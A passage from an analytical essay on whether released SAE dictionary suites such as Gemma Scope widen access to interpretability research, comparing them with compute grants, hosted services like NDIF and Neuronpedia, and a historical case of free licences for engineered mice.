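They estimated that saving the activations in advance would have required about 2 terabytes of disk space and a read speed of at least 500 megabytes a second. That much space holds only about 240 million activations from Llama-3.1-8B, far fewer than the 8 billion that Google used for most dictionaries. A group with ordinary disks can therefore train from a saved store only if an SAE can learn from the same activations more than once.

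### How far repetition can replace new activations

Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov tested this in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (November 2026). Training repeatedly on the same stored activations cannot teach an SAE about a concept missing from them. If a concept occurs on a fraction $p$ of tokens, and tokens are independent, a store of $U$ activations will lack it with probability $(1-p)^U$. For a concept that occurs once in 10 million tokens, that probability is 90% with 1 million activations but only 2% with 40 million. Real tokens are not independent, so the team used this calculation to motivate the experiment, not as a guarantee.

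The main experiment consisted of 96 SAE training runs on activations from the residual stream at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, using web text. The team combined four dictionary sizes with three training lengths, measured in activations including repeats, and tried eight store sizes for each combination. The largest store held enough activations to train without repeats, while the SAE had to go through the smallest 128 times. The team scored each SAE by explained variance, the share of the variation in unseen activations that it reproduces. A store counted as large enough if the SAE trained on it scored within 0.005 of the best for that combination.

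Very small stores did badly. With about 16,000 latents and the shortest training, 1 million different activations gave a score of 0.580, compared with 0.639 when all 128 million were new. But scores soon levelled off as the store grew, and 8 million activations were enough to meet the rule. The table gives the smallest sufficient store for each combination, with the storage reduction in brackets.

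| Latents | 128 million activations of training | 640 million | 1.28 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 8 million (16×) | 20 million (32×) | 20 million (64×) |
| 32,000 | 16 million (8×) | 40 million (16×) | 40 million (32×) |
| 64,000 | 16 million (8×) | 80 million (8×) | 80 million (16×) |
| 128,000 | 16 million (8×) | 80 million (8×) | 160 million (8×) |

At the longest training length, doubling the dictionary size doubled the size of the store required. Training the three smaller dictionaries for longer than 640 million activations did not require a larger store, so the saving grew with the length of training.

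The team also fitted a formula for how many new activations a repeated store is worth:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = U\left[1 + R^*\left(1 - e^{-R/R^*}\right)\right]$$

Here $R$ is the number of repeats after the first pass, and $R^*$ sets how quickly repeats lose their value. The fitted $R^*$ is about 17 for a dictionary with 32,000 latents. At that value, a store of 40 million activations used 16 times is worth about 440 million new ones. A store of 5 million used 128 times trains the SAE for just as long but is worth only about 90 million. $R^*$ falls by about 30% each time the dictionary doubles in size, so larger dictionaries benefit less from repetition.

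The same levelling-off appeared at two other layers of Llama, in three Qwen3 models and with other types of SAE, but the size of the store needed varied. With 32,000 latents and 640 million activations of training, 40 million different activations were enough for Python code, while mathematical text needed 80 million. At that training length, tightening the tolerance from 0.005 to 0.0025 doubled the required store for three of the four dictionary sizes, and the saving for the largest dictionary fell to a factor of 4.

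Good reconstruction does not guarantee useful latents, so Koriagin and colleagues also ran standard interpretability tests on 24 of the SAEs. Accuracy at picking out known concepts hardly changed with the size of the store. Scores for automatic labels were high throughout, but for the dictionaries with 32,000 and 64,000 latents they came close to their best only when the store reached 160 million activations, two to four times the recommended size.

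Feature absorption, by contrast, got worse in the same two dictionaries as the store grew. In this failure, a latent for a general concept, such as words beginning with S, stays inactive on a word because a more specific latent activates instead. A store chosen for good reconstruction may therefore not be the best one for absorption, though this is not a reason to avoid repetition. Chanin's audit found weaknesses in such measures, so a flat curve is also weak evidence that nothing changed.

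The team trained each SAE in the grid only once, so some differences may be due to chance. It did not measure running time, and its longest runs used less than a sixth of the text that Google used for most dictionaries. Whether million-latent dictionaries would tolerate as much repetition remains untested.

Even so, the savings are large enough to matter to an academic group. An activation from Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, or 8,192 bytes at two bytes each. A store of 40 million activations takes about 330 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary solid-state drive, while 640 million would take 5.2 terabytes. One H100 running at 40% of its peak speed can generate the smaller store in about 12 minutes. That is a sixteenth of the computing needed to generate the larger one, but the SAE still has to train on 640 million activations, so the total computing falls by a factor of about four.

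This further weakens premise A2 for a group that needs one dictionary, because the forward pass took more than half the compute. It also makes a store of raw activations small enough to share over the internet, but few people would need to download activations they could generate in less than an hour.

### What outsiders can download

Neuronpedia is the main public source of example texts. Lin (2025), in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, reported that its public data exceeded 4 terabytes in March 2025 and covered 11 models, with over 60 million latents and other directions, 50 million explanations and 3 billion activations. That is about 50 activations per latent, each a passage of text with the latent's strength on every token. The total had passed 5 terabytes by late November 2026. The non-profit Decode Research runs the site with support from several funders, including Anthropic, so a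 third party bears part of the cost of making developers' dictionaries usable.

Neuronpedia's page for one Llama Scope latent gives it the label "references to datasets and their usability", written by GPT-4o mini. The latent is active on 0.004% of tokens and raises the probability of "data" and "publicly", but also of fragments such as "urat". Neuronpedia finds examples for such pages by running the model on 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each, or about 3.1 million tokens. A latent that is active once in 10 million tokens would probably have no examples. Labels can also lack scores, as on the page for one Gemma Scope latent, so users have to judge whether to trust them.

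The saving is modest for one SAE but large for a whole model. According to Neuronpedia's set-up guide, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, producing these pages for one SAE takes between 30 minutes and a few hours. At an hour each, the 126 SAEs needed to cover Gemma 2 9B would take more than five days. Labelling the latents is a separate job, and an SAE with 131,072 latents needs at least that many explanations from a language model.

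Users can retrieve all of this data through an API. Neuronpedia's *API and Exports* also links to complete downloads for some SAEs. Users can email to request others, which the staff can usually supply within 48 hours.

Cached results are much less useful to other researchers. According to its *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025), Neuronpedia saves the activations from certain searches and steering experiments. This reduces the load on its GPUs and saves about 10 seconds when someone reopens the page. Other people cannot browse these results unless the user shares a link.

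Example texts and labels make premise A4 easier to satisfy, since a student can search them for latents about legal language without a GPU. The student can also install Neuronpedia's software on an ordinary computer (the guide recommends at least 16 gigabytes of memory) and import the data for chosen dictionaries. But the downloaded data covers only the passages that Neuronpedia has already run through the model. To find out which latents are active on a new court ruling, the student needs access to a running model, either locally or on someone else's server.

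## How a released artifact differs from a grant of compute

The student with the court ruling needs time on a machine, which a grant of GPU hours would provide and a free dictionary does not. The student could also use the hours to train a dictionary for another model. Comparing the two kinds of help requires measuring what a release is worth to its users, and the compute totals that developers publish are a poor guide to that.

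### Measuring the subsidy

The maker's cost, $M$, is what the developer spent. For Gemma Scope it comes to about 130,000 dollars at rental prices, if the chips run at 40% of their peak speed. Three other amounts differ from one researcher to the next:

- The substitute cost, $c$, is what it would cost this researcher to get an adequate substitute, including failed runs and any hired help.
- The avoided cost, $a$, is what the researcher would in fact have spent on a substitute if the release had not existed.
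- The value to the user, $v$, is the smallest unrestricted research grant that the researcher would accept in place of the artifact.

They always fall in the same order:

$$a \le v \le c$$

A researcher who would have made a substitute saves its full cost, so all three are equal. A researcher who would not have made one saves nothing, so $a$ is zero, although the artifact may still be useful. Neither would insist on a grant larger than $c$ in place of the artifact, because $c$ dollars would buy the substitute.

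Usually $c$ is far smaller than $M$, because few projects need a whole suite. Four imaginary researchers illustrate how much the amounts can differ. Ada has booked GPUs to train a dictionary with 131,072 latents on a layer halfway through Gemma 2 9B. She downloads Google's instead and saves between 240 and 960 dollars, depending on how efficiently her code would have run. A cheque for the same sum would have left her equally well off, so her $a$, $v$ and $c$ are equal, each under 1% of $M$.

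Bruno needs a dictionary for the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and has no special requirements for it. Without Google's release, he would have trained a small one like Chanin's, which takes about 12 hours on an H100 and costs 36 dollars. Lieberum and colleagues at Google trained theirs on more than five times as much text. The extra text may make their dictionary better, but it doesn't increase the amount Bruno saves, because he would never have paid to train on it.

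Chiara teaches at a college with no GPUs and has never trained an SAE. She wants to follow one behaviour through all 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B. Training the 126 SAEs she needs would cost 12,000 to 49,000 dollars, excluding labour. She would never have spent that, so her avoided cost is zero. But the released SAEs let her start the project, provided she can find somewhere to run the model. If she would give them up for 5,000 dollars of general research money, they are worth 5,000 dollars to her.

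Dmitri wants to know when, during training, a model starts to represent a speaker's nationality. To find out, he needs to run simple probes on dozens of saved versions of a non-profit laboratory's model. Gemma Scope is no use to him, but 500 dollars in cash would help.

The total saving from a release is the sum of $a$ over all its users, so a suite can save more compute than it took to produce. For Gemma Scope, this would take about 550 users like Ada, each of whom would otherwise have trained one mid-sized dictionary. But total savings are a bad measure of access. Of these four people, only Chiara enters the field because of the release, and she adds nothing to the total.

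### A change in relative prices

Premise S1 of the steering argument is that a release lowers the cost of one method on one model family. Suppose a researcher has $1,000 for compute. A study with probes costs $100. A study with a dictionary costs $1,000, including $900 to train the dictionary. Each new study looks at a different layer, so it needs a new dictionary. The researcher can afford one dictionary study or ten probe studies.

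If a developer releases a suite for this model, both kinds of study cost 100 dollars, and the researcher can afford ten in any mix. If a funder sends 900 dollars instead, the researcher can afford one dictionary study and nine probe studies, or nineteen probe studies, because a dictionary study still costs ten times as much as a probe study.

A release also changes the relative cost of studying different models. Before the release, a dictionary study cost $1,000 on any model of this size. Afterwards, it costs $100 on the developer's model and $1,000 on a rival's, unless someone has released a suite for the rival's model too.

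S1 is therefore true almost by construction. The size of the change in relative prices depends on the substitute cost, not on what the developer spent. The release takes 36 dollars off the cost of Bruno's project, which would hardly tempt anyone to change plans, but at least 12,000 dollars off Chiara's. So the change is largest for the people and projects on which the access argument also relies. For Ada's planned study, the release works like a cheque, but it also makes the other 125 places in Gemma 2 9B free for her next study, which a cheque of the same size would not do. S2 concerns whether researchers respond to such changes.

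### Help in kind when copying is nearly free

Economists have long compared help in kind with cash, mostly in studies of welfare. Governments in most countries provide far more health care, housing, child care and food than cash, as Cunha notes in *Testing Paternalism*. Yet a rational recipient should like the same value in cash at least as much, because cash can buy the same good or something else. Citing a 2008 survey by Janet Currie and Firouz Gahvari, Cunha adds that many of these programmes are motivated by the ability to change what recipients consume. On this view, a donor who gives a dictionary instead of its cash value narrows the recipient's options, whether or not the donor intends to.

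But the comparison assumes equal value, and food worth 100 dollars costs the donor roughly 100 dollars however many people need it. A dictionary is different, because once someone has paid for the training, another copy costs only the bandwidth. Ignoring that small cost, a donor who wants to help $n$ researchers gets more for the money from a release than from cash when

$$M < v_1 + v_2 + \dots + v_n$$

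Releasing an artifact is a better buy than unrestricted grants if it costs less than the grants needed to make every user equally well off. For Gemma Scope, this holds with 100 research groups if the suite is worth more than 1,300 dollars to the average group, and with 1,000 groups if it is worth more than 130 dollars.

In-kind help also means the donor doesn't have to choose recipients. Almost anyone would apply for cash, so a donor has to screen the applicants, but only people who have a use for SAE weights will download them.

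Gemma Scope took the equivalent of about 44,000 H100-hours at 40% of peak. If that compute were split equally among the same 100 groups, each would get 440 hours. At the speed of Chanin's runs, a group could use them to train 36 small SAEs on Gemma 2 2B. Alternatively, it could train five of Ada's dictionaries at 40% of peak, or one at 10%. But 440 hours is far less than the 4,100 that Chiara's project needs. With ten groups, each would get 4,400 hours, and an efficient one could train all 126 dictionaries. With a thousand, each would get 44 hours, enough for three small SAEs, while the released suite could serve all of them at once.

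The suite helps less when dictionaries are a small part of a project. A grant of 440 hours would have covered at least half of the experiments listed in Chanin's audit of SAE benchmarks, while free dictionaries would have covered at most an eighth. The audit also needed snapshots from many stages of training, which finished dictionaries do not provide.

A hundred separate grants would also produce more varied research. Some groups would duplicate each other's work, but others would study models that no developer has covered or try methods other than SAEs. If they published their dictionaries, everyone could use those too. With a single suite, any flaw in the training recipe affects every project that uses the suite.

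### Sharing a running model

Real compute programmes come with conditions that the hypothetical 440 hours did not. One of the closest alternatives to a released suite is the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a publicly funded service led by Northeastern University that gives researchers access to running models.

A supercomputing centre normally allocates whole machines, and the researcher has to load the model and divide it among the GPUs. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus et al., 2024) describes a system in which many people share one loaded copy of a model. The researcher writes an experiment on a laptop with the NNsight software library. The library records the steps without running them and sends them to a server, which runs the model with those steps inserted and returns only the values the researcher asked to keep. In one example, a few lines of code set three neurons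 in Llama-3.1-8B to a high value, and the model produces "lie" where it would have produced "truth".

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built this partly in response to their survey of 184 interpretability papers. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, even after much better open-weight models had come out. They suggest that engineering and infrastructure were part of the obstacle. If they are right, GPU hours alone would not have been enough to let researchers study the better models.

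The service is small. NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* lists 32 GPUs: eight H200s in one machine and four A40s in each of six others. It also counts more than 110 papers that used NDIF or NNsight, but some of them may not have used the shared GPUs, since NNsight also runs on people's own hardware. The H200 machine has about 1.1 terabytes of GPU memory. At two bytes per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B takes up 0.8 terabytes, which leaves too little room to load DeepSeek-R1, the other very large model listed, at the same time.

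Users choose their own method and have a fairly free choice of model. According to NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*, they can load open models on demand, including checkpoints, which are versions saved during training. Dmitri could therefore run his probes on NDIF. NDIF does not remove the need for dictionaries, but the two work well together. For example, NDIF hosts Llama-3.1-8B, the model that Llama Scope covers, so a student with no GPU could use the Fudan group's dictionaries on it.

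The terms for people outside the United States are less clear. NDIF's *The Fabric* limits the publicly funded computing to users with a US affiliation or collaborator, while NDIF's *Get Started* describes all hosted models as open for public use.

### Public machine time

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) is a US programme that matches researchers with machines, software and model access from public agencies and companies. It began as a pilot in 2024 and has since supported over 800 research projects, according to the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which leads it. Bruch (2026) reports a five-year, $35 million award for a permanent operations centre. Interpretability is a small part of the programme's scope. The projects in NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* include NDIF, but they range from identifying crop pests to planning cancer treatment.

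Compute grants are large enough to matter for premise A2, the claim that academics cannot afford adequate dictionaries. *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) lists the machines available, including DeltaAI in Illinois, whose 456 H100s could do the computing for Gemma Scope in about four days at 40% of peak. No single project would get the whole machine for four days, but the amounts people request are of the same order. One sample request, which the presenters label excellent, plans 200 training runs of 500 hours each on A100s. The applicants expect an H100 to be twice as fast, so the plan needs about 50,000 H100-hours, slightly more than Gemma Scope.

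Although that sample illustrates a good application rather than what the programme granted, it still weakens A2 for experienced US groups that need a suite and are willing to apply for one. It weakens A2 much less for a beginner like Chiara, because reviewers consider the team's experience. Michael and Middelkoop list failure to show experience at a similar scale among the common pitfalls. She could start with a smaller allocation of up to three months, which the programme decides on within two weeks. A full request requires a three-page proposal, up to three months for a decision and another one to three weeks for access to the machine, whereas Ada's dictionary downloads in half a minute.

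NAIRR leaves the choice of model to the applicant. It also leaves the method open, subject to peer review.

### Developers' credits and volunteers' dictionaries

Developers also give away computing, on conditions that vary widely even within one company. Google's *Introducing Gemma 3* announced awards of 10,000 dollars in cloud credits for academic research based on Gemma 3. At an assumed 3 dollars per H100-hour, an award would pay for between 10 and 40 dictionaries like Ada's. The recipient can choose the method but has to work with Gemma 3. Google's general research credits aren't tied to a model. As of 2024, Google offered up to 5,000 dollars to faculty and 1,000 to doctoral students in any academic field. At that price, even the student award would cover one of Ada's dictionaries at 10% of peak.

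Other Google schemes specify the hardware. Google's *TPU Research Cloud* offers free use of a cluster of more than 1,000 TPUs. In return, users must share their research publicly and be willing to give Google detailed feedback on the platform. For 2026, Google also offered gifts of $25,000 to $100,000 with TPU time, according to *Unlock Funding and Compute for Your ML Research!*, a university laboratory's notice to its members. The gift is unrestricted, so this scheme is the closest of these to cash, but applicants must propose work that advances machine learning or brings TPUs into teaching.

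Anthropic's credits are of limited use for interpretability. *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026) describes awards, usually of 1,000 dollars, for work on safety topics that the company considers high priority. The credits pay for queries to its standard models, which return text, not activations. A researcher could use them to label latents from an open model's dictionary. For a dictionary with 131,072 latents, 1,000 dollars is about three-quarters of a cent per label. Competition is strong, since the company sometimes receives thousands of applications in a week.

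Anthropic's fellowships are far more generous. Almeida (2026), in *Anthropic Opens AI Safety Fellows Program With $15K Monthly Compute*, reports about $15,000 of compute a month for four months, on top of a stipend. The total, about $60,000, buys 20,000 H100-hours at $3 each, nearly half of what Gemma Scope took. Mechanistic interpretability is eligible, and fellows mainly use open models and public interfaces. But projects have to fit Anthropic's research priorities, and fellows work full-time with a mentor from the company, so the program reaches few people and directly influences their choice of topic.

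Volunteers also release artifacts. Chanin's SAEs for Gemma 4 and the Fudan group's suite for Llama are free downloads, like Google's, and they change relative prices in the same way, but someone other than the model's developer decided what to train. Users are still limited to what has been released, and a volunteer who picks a popular company's model makes research on that model even cheaper.

| Help | What the researcher gets | Who chooses the method | Who chooses the model |
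|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's suite | Finished dictionaries | Developer | Developer |
| Volunteer's dictionaries | Finished dictionaries | Volunteer | Volunteer |
| NDIF | Shared use of running models | Researcher | Researcher, among open models NDIF can load |
| NAIRR | Machine time, for up to 12 months | Researcher, subject to review | Researcher |
| TPU Research Cloud | Free use of TPUs | Researcher, if it runs on TPUs | Researcher |
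| Gemma 3 awards | 10,000 dollars in cloud credits | Researcher | Google |
| Anthropic's API credits | Usually 1,000 dollars of queries | Researcher, without activations | Anthropic |
| Anthropic fellowship | About 60,000 dollars of computing in total | Fellow and mentor | Fellow and mentor, mostly among open models |

### Steering by grants

A defender of releases can reply that grants steer research too, because eligibility rules determine who can do the work. NAIRR requires every user to work through an eligible organisation physically based in the United States, and Anthropic cannot provide credits in countries where Claude is unavailable. Researchers can use Google's dictionaries without applying, so in this respect the release is more open than a grant.

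Grant-makers also favour certain topics. NAIRR's focus areas currently include improving the interpretability of AI, which helps this field, but the agencies could revise them. A group whose code assumes Nvidia GPUs may have to adapt it or wait for an Nvidia machine, because some of the available machines use Intel's Gaudi chips or Cerebras processors.

Grants of compute are also help in kind. A researcher cannot pay a doctoral student with GPU hours, so these grants make compute-heavy methods cheaper relative to methods that need a lot of human time. NAIRR's reviewers assess whether a project needs the computing it requests. A plan to train hundreds of dictionaries passes that test more easily than Dmitri's probes do, even if the probes would help answer a better question.

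The reply shows that compute grants are not neutral, but they still differ from a released suite. A researcher can use a NAIRR award to train a dictionary on any open model, or for work that needs no dictionary, while Gemma Scope provides dictionaries only for Gemma models. The reply is stronger when the realistic alternative is credits from the model's developer. If an academic would otherwise have accepted 10,000 dollars in credits to study Gemma 3, the release of Gemma Scope 2 did little to change which model that person studied, though it may have changed the method.

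Companies have some influence inside the public programme too. Each organisation that supplies resources to NAIRR has a representative on the committee that matches approved projects to machines. Michael and Middelkoop note that applicants who want only government-funded resources can ask to be invisible to the non-government partners.

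## Who has been able to do research because of the releases

Funders know who receives their grants because people have to apply. Anyone can download a released dictionary without applying, so it is much harder to check the access argument's conclusion that releases let a wider range of people do interpretability research.

Wider access to interpretability research could mean that people publish in the field for the first time, that new institutions and countries appear in it, or that established researchers finish projects they would otherwise have had to drop. Downloads and citations measure how much the releases are used, not whether they widened access. A researcher who would otherwise have trained her own dictionary and one who could not have started without Google's each add one download and one citation.

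### How many studies use existing dictionaries

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Luxembourg, provides the best count of use. It classifies 138 studies gathered by 12 October 2026. At least 64 of these (46%) use or compare existing dictionaries and do not build one as their main contribution. The true number may be higher, because the paper reports counts for pairs of labels, and the 64 are the studies that both adopt a dictionary and use it to describe what a model represents.

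Reuse is therefore common, but the figure covers volunteers' dictionaries as well as developers' suites. Lamsiyah and colleagues don't give totals by suite, such as Gemma Scope or Llama Scope, or by authors' institution. Their online register has fields for each study's model and dictionary, so someone could add the authors' affiliations and calculate these totals.

The studies' dates support the access argument only weakly. Gemma Scope and Llama Scope both came out in 2024. Nineteen of the studies are from 2023 and 2024, 53 from 2025 and 66 from the first nine and a half months of 2026. But research on language models was growing quickly anyway, and Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against reading their figures as a growth curve, partly because they date a 2024 preprint by its later publication.

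Among the studies that use someone else's dictionaries, 55 edit something, such as by turning a latent up or down to change the model's behaviour, while only seven trace how one step of a computation leads to the next. (A study can appear in both counts.) Editing one latent takes one dictionary and a running model, whereas tracing usually takes dictionaries at many layers and much more memory, which may explain part of the gap. Tracing is also harder to do well, and suites of transcoders are newer than suites of SAEs.

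### What users still had to compute

Some projects need very little computing after the download. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, Gallifant and colleagues (2025) ran unmodified Gemma models on labelled text, encoded the activations with public dictionaries and trained simple classifiers on the encoded activations. Such a project might cover 10 million tokens, or roughly 1,500 court rulings of 5,000 words each. Running the first half of Gemma 2 9B on that much text takes between 4 and 14 minutes on an H100. The model occupies about 18 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and a dictionary with 131,072 latents adds 3.8 gigabytes, so both just fit on a 24-gigabyte graphics card. Premise A4, that academics can afford the costs that remain after the download, easily holds for such projects.

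Other projects depend on having many dictionaries at once. Li and colleagues (2026), also covered in the survey, traced how Gemma 2 2B judges the sentiment of a sentence, using Gemma Scope dictionaries for the residual stream, the MLPs and the attention blocks. Covering all three in each of the model's 26 layers takes 78 dictionaries. Training a substitute set, with 16,384 latents per dictionary and 8 billion tokens of activations shared among them, would take 220 to 880 H100-hours and cost $660 to $2,650. A group with one H100 would need between nine days and five weeks. Some groups would have trained their own set, but others would have picked a different project.

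Researchers who rely on downloads are also limited to what has been released. When Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) compared ways of making Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer in a chosen language, they could test SAEs at only five layers because none were available for the others.

Of the studies in this section, *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) used the most computing. It developed a way to test whether a written description fits a latent. The researchers, who work in Berlin at the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute, the Technical University and a related institute, used two Gemma Scope dictionaries for layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, one with 16,384 latents and one with 65,536. To write their own descriptions, they first had to find the thousand sentences that activated each latent most strongly, out of 89 million sentences containing 2.3 billion tokens. The search took 524 A100-hours for the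 smaller dictionary and 622 for the larger.

Training a substitute for the smaller dictionary on 8 billion tokens would have taken about 65 to 270 A100-hours, assuming the chip ran at 10% to 40% of its peak speed. The search for examples therefore took at least about twice as long as training the dictionary would have. Much of that time was due to the software handling one SAE layer at a time. The same team searched for examples for all 239,616 neurons of Gemma 2 2B in 185 hours, because one pass through the model covered every layer. Including the searches for two models' neurons and the runs left out of the paper, this stage took 4,920 GPU-hours, or 26 days of continuous use of the team's eight A100s.

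Chanin's audit of SAE benchmarks gives a lower figure for a different task. One part of the audit tested four published dictionaries (two from Gemma Scope, one from Llama Scope and one for GPT-2 small) five times each with different random seeds, to measure how much the scores vary by chance. This took about 40 H100-hours and $30 of queries to OpenAI's models. Newly trained dictionaries would have been a poor substitute, because other researchers already use the published ones and need to know how far to trust their scores.

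The cost of training a dictionary would not have kept Puri's group or Chanin out of interpretability research. Puri's group, in Berlin, had eight A100s, and Chanin trained 16 SAEs on Gemma 2 2B for the same paper. The releases saved them work and gave them standard objects to study. But two cases can't settle whether the releases made research possible for others, and people who report their GPU-hours in detail tend to have used a lot of them.

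### Labels and the cost of checking them

Puri and colleagues paid about $2.35 per thousand latents to have a language model write the labels, which comes to $39 for their smaller dictionary and about $310 for one with 131,072 latents. Chiara's 126 dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B contain 16.5 million latents, so labelling them all at that rate would cost about $39,000, comparable to the cost of training the dictionaries. Hardly any project needs every label, but searching a whole model for latents about legal language requires most of them.

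Neuronpedia's free labels vary in quality. One latent in the smaller dictionary responds to strings of random letters, but its Neuronpedia label at the time was about JavaScript code. Puri and colleagues found that their own descriptions generally scored better than Neuronpedia's on this dictionary. They had searched over 700 times as much text as Neuronpedia normally uses, but they had also changed the instructions to the language model, so the extra text may not be the reason.

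Even with more computing, the team mislabeled a latent in the larger dictionary that responds to line breaks. They had split their text into single sentences, which removed the line breaks, so their software had no good examples for the latent and described it as responding to mathematical expressions. Neuronpedia had suitable examples, but its label, about function definitions in code, was also wrong.

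Neuronpedia has since replaced many of these labels. According to its newsletter *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*, the new labels come from a method designed for stronger language models and cover both dictionaries that the Berlin group studied. Everyone who uses the site benefits from an improvement like this, whereas a group that makes its own labels has to pay to make them again.

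Users still have to check the labels they depend on. The tests in *FADE* show what a thorough check involves:

- Clarity: a language model writes new text from the description, and the latent should be more active on it than on ordinary text.
- Responsiveness: the latent should be more active on real text that expresses the concept than on real text that does not.
- Purity: the latent's strongest activations should all be on text that expresses the concept.
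- Faithfulness: changing the latent's strength should make the model write about the concept more often.

Puri and colleagues ran 25,000 such checks on the smaller dictionary's latents in 624 GPU-hours, or about a minute and a half each. They attribute part of that time to a poor software configuration. At that speed, checking every latent in the dictionary once would take about 400 GPU-hours. A project whose conclusions depend on ten latents would need 15 GPU-minutes, plus time for a person to read the examples.

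### Evaluation and circuit tracing

Testing a finished dictionary takes fairly little compute. By Chanin's timings, four of the standard tests take 20 to 40 minutes each on an H100, and two more take 5 to 15 minutes, so the set takes about one and a half to three hours. Evaluation used far more compute than training in that project because it covered 244 snapshots of SAEs at different stages of training.

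Someone who downloads a well-known dictionary may not need to run the tests, because the makers of the benchmark publish scores for some of them. Chanin repeated nine of the published measurements on one Gemma Scope dictionary, and eight were within about 0.01 of the original. The ninth differed by 0.04, which was small enough to be due to chance on that test.

A4 becomes doubtful for circuit tracing on a large model. Gemma Scope 2 has ordinary transcoders for every layer of Gemma 3 27B. The narrow ones have 16,384 latents per layer and take up about 22 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and the model takes up another 54. That leaves about 4 of an H100's 80 gigabytes for the intermediate results of tracing, so in practice a user needs a second GPU or software that moves data in and out of slower memory. The wide transcoders have 262,144 latents per layer and take up about 350 gigabytes,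 so holding them and the model takes at least six H100s. Google has paid for the training, but a department with one or two GPUs still can't use the wide set at a reasonable speed.

### What a hosted service takes over

Neuronpedia runs some models on its own machines, so its users don't need a GPU. The largest model mentioned in its newsletter is Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, more than a single H100 can hold. Neuronpedia offers it with a dictionary from Goodfire. Users can see which latents are active on a new prompt and change their strength to see what the model writes.

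The service suits small experiments better than large ones. A batch request to the 70B model can contain up to four prompts of 256 tokens each, so the 10 million tokens of court rulings would take nearly 10,000 requests. The user would also have to cut every ruling into short pieces, leaving the model with less context. The service also covers only some layers. The Llama 3.3 dictionary is for layer 50 only, and Gemma 2 27B had pages for three layers at the time of the newsletter.

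Neuronpedia can also draw circuit graphs for Gemma 2 2B, using either Google's transcoders or cross-layer transcoders from Anthropic's fellows. It lists a project by Giuseppe Birardi that partly automates the interpretation of the site's graphs by grouping latents that stand for the same concept. Projects like this one are good candidates for research that the releases made possible, because the site supplied the graphs. But we can't tell from a list of projects which ones would have gone ahead anyway. The newsletter also advertises the 70B model as arriving "just in time for your ICLR rebuttals", so at least some users were already submitting papers at the level of ICLR, a major machine-learning conference.

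| Remaining cost | Size | Does Neuronpedia remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Running the model | Gemma 2 9B with one dictionary: 22 GB of memory, and 4 to 14 H100-minutes for 10 million tokens | Yes, for short prompts on the models it hosts |
| Finding example texts | 524 A100-hours for 16,384 latents (Puri and colleagues) | Yes, with examples from much less text |
| Writing labels | $2.35 per thousand latents (Puri and colleagues) | Yes, where it has labels |
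| Checking labels | About 1.5 GPU-minutes per latent (Puri and colleagues) | No |
| Testing a dictionary | 1.5 to 3 H100-hours (Chanin) | No, but the benchmark's makers publish some scores |
| Tracing circuits | Gemma 3 27B: 76 to 400 GB, before intermediate results | Only for some smaller models, such as Gemma 2 2B |

NDIF, the public service that lets many researchers share one running model, fills some of these gaps because it accepts whole experiments. With both services, A4 holds for most projects that use a few dictionaries on small or medium-sized models, but it fails for many university groups that want to trace circuits in the largest models, or to label and check whole suites themselves.

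### What happened when genetically engineered mice became easier to get

Finding out how many of the people who can afford the remaining costs are new requires comparing what happened after a release with what would have happened without it. Economists have done this in genetics, where a research tool also became free to academics.

In the early 1990s, researchers developed hundreds of varieties of mice using two patented technologies that DuPont controlled. One, Cre-lox, lets researchers delete a gene in chosen tissues. The other produced Oncomice, which are prone to cancer. DuPont set strict licensing terms for academic use. In the late 1990s, it signed agreements with the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) that gave academics a free licence and dropped any claim on their later discoveries. The non-profit Jackson Laboratory would distribute the mice. Russo's *Technology Transfer Pact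 Could Be A Model for Future Agreements* reports that the Cre-lox agreement was meant to preserve DuPont's ability to earn money from commercial uses.

Each variety of mouse has a journal article describing its creation. In *Of Mice and Academics*, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2008) tracked citations to more than 2,000 of these articles, about 10% of which described mice covered by the agreements. They used differences-in-differences, which compares the change in citations for covered mice with the change for other mice. Suppose, for illustration, that articles on covered mice went from 10 citations a year to 15, while articles on other mice went from 10 to 12. The increase of 2 presumably reflects growth in the field, so the method attributes the remaining 3 to the agreements. The comparison is fairly convincing because the agreements surprised mouse geneticists, who had little chance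 to change their plans in advance.

Citations to the affected articles rose significantly relative to the others. Murray and colleagues found that most of the additional citations came from researchers at institutions that had not cited that mouse before. The citing articles also appeared in a wider range of journals and used many more keywords that were absent from earlier articles citing the mouse.

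The kind of new research depended on what had restricted researchers before. Cre-lox mice had been hard to obtain, and the increase in their citations came from basic research journals. Oncomice had been available, but researchers had to sign further licences as their work moved toward applications. Citations of Oncomice rose in applied journals too.

The published version, *Of Mice and Academics* (Aghion, Murray and colleagues, 2016), confirms that the agreements brought in new researchers and more varied lines of work, and finds that they did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice. A free suite of dictionaries could similarly discourage people from making their own, but so far some, such as the Fudan group and Chanin, have continued to make them.

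This is evidence that free access to a research tool can widen who uses it, but it only partly applies to dictionaries. The study measures how a tool spreads among institutions and doesn't show whether those institutions are new to the field. An institution new to one type of mouse may have worked with other mice for decades, just as a laboratory new to Gemma Scope may have trained its own SAEs on another model.

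The barrier was also different, because DuPont's restrictions were legal and a laboratory could not get around them by spending a little more. Nobody needs Google's permission to train an SAE on Gemma 2, and a small one costs tens of dollars. For a single SAE on a small model, the effect on who takes part should therefore be weaker than it was for the mice. The comparison is closer for a large suite of SAEs, which most university groups could not afford to produce.

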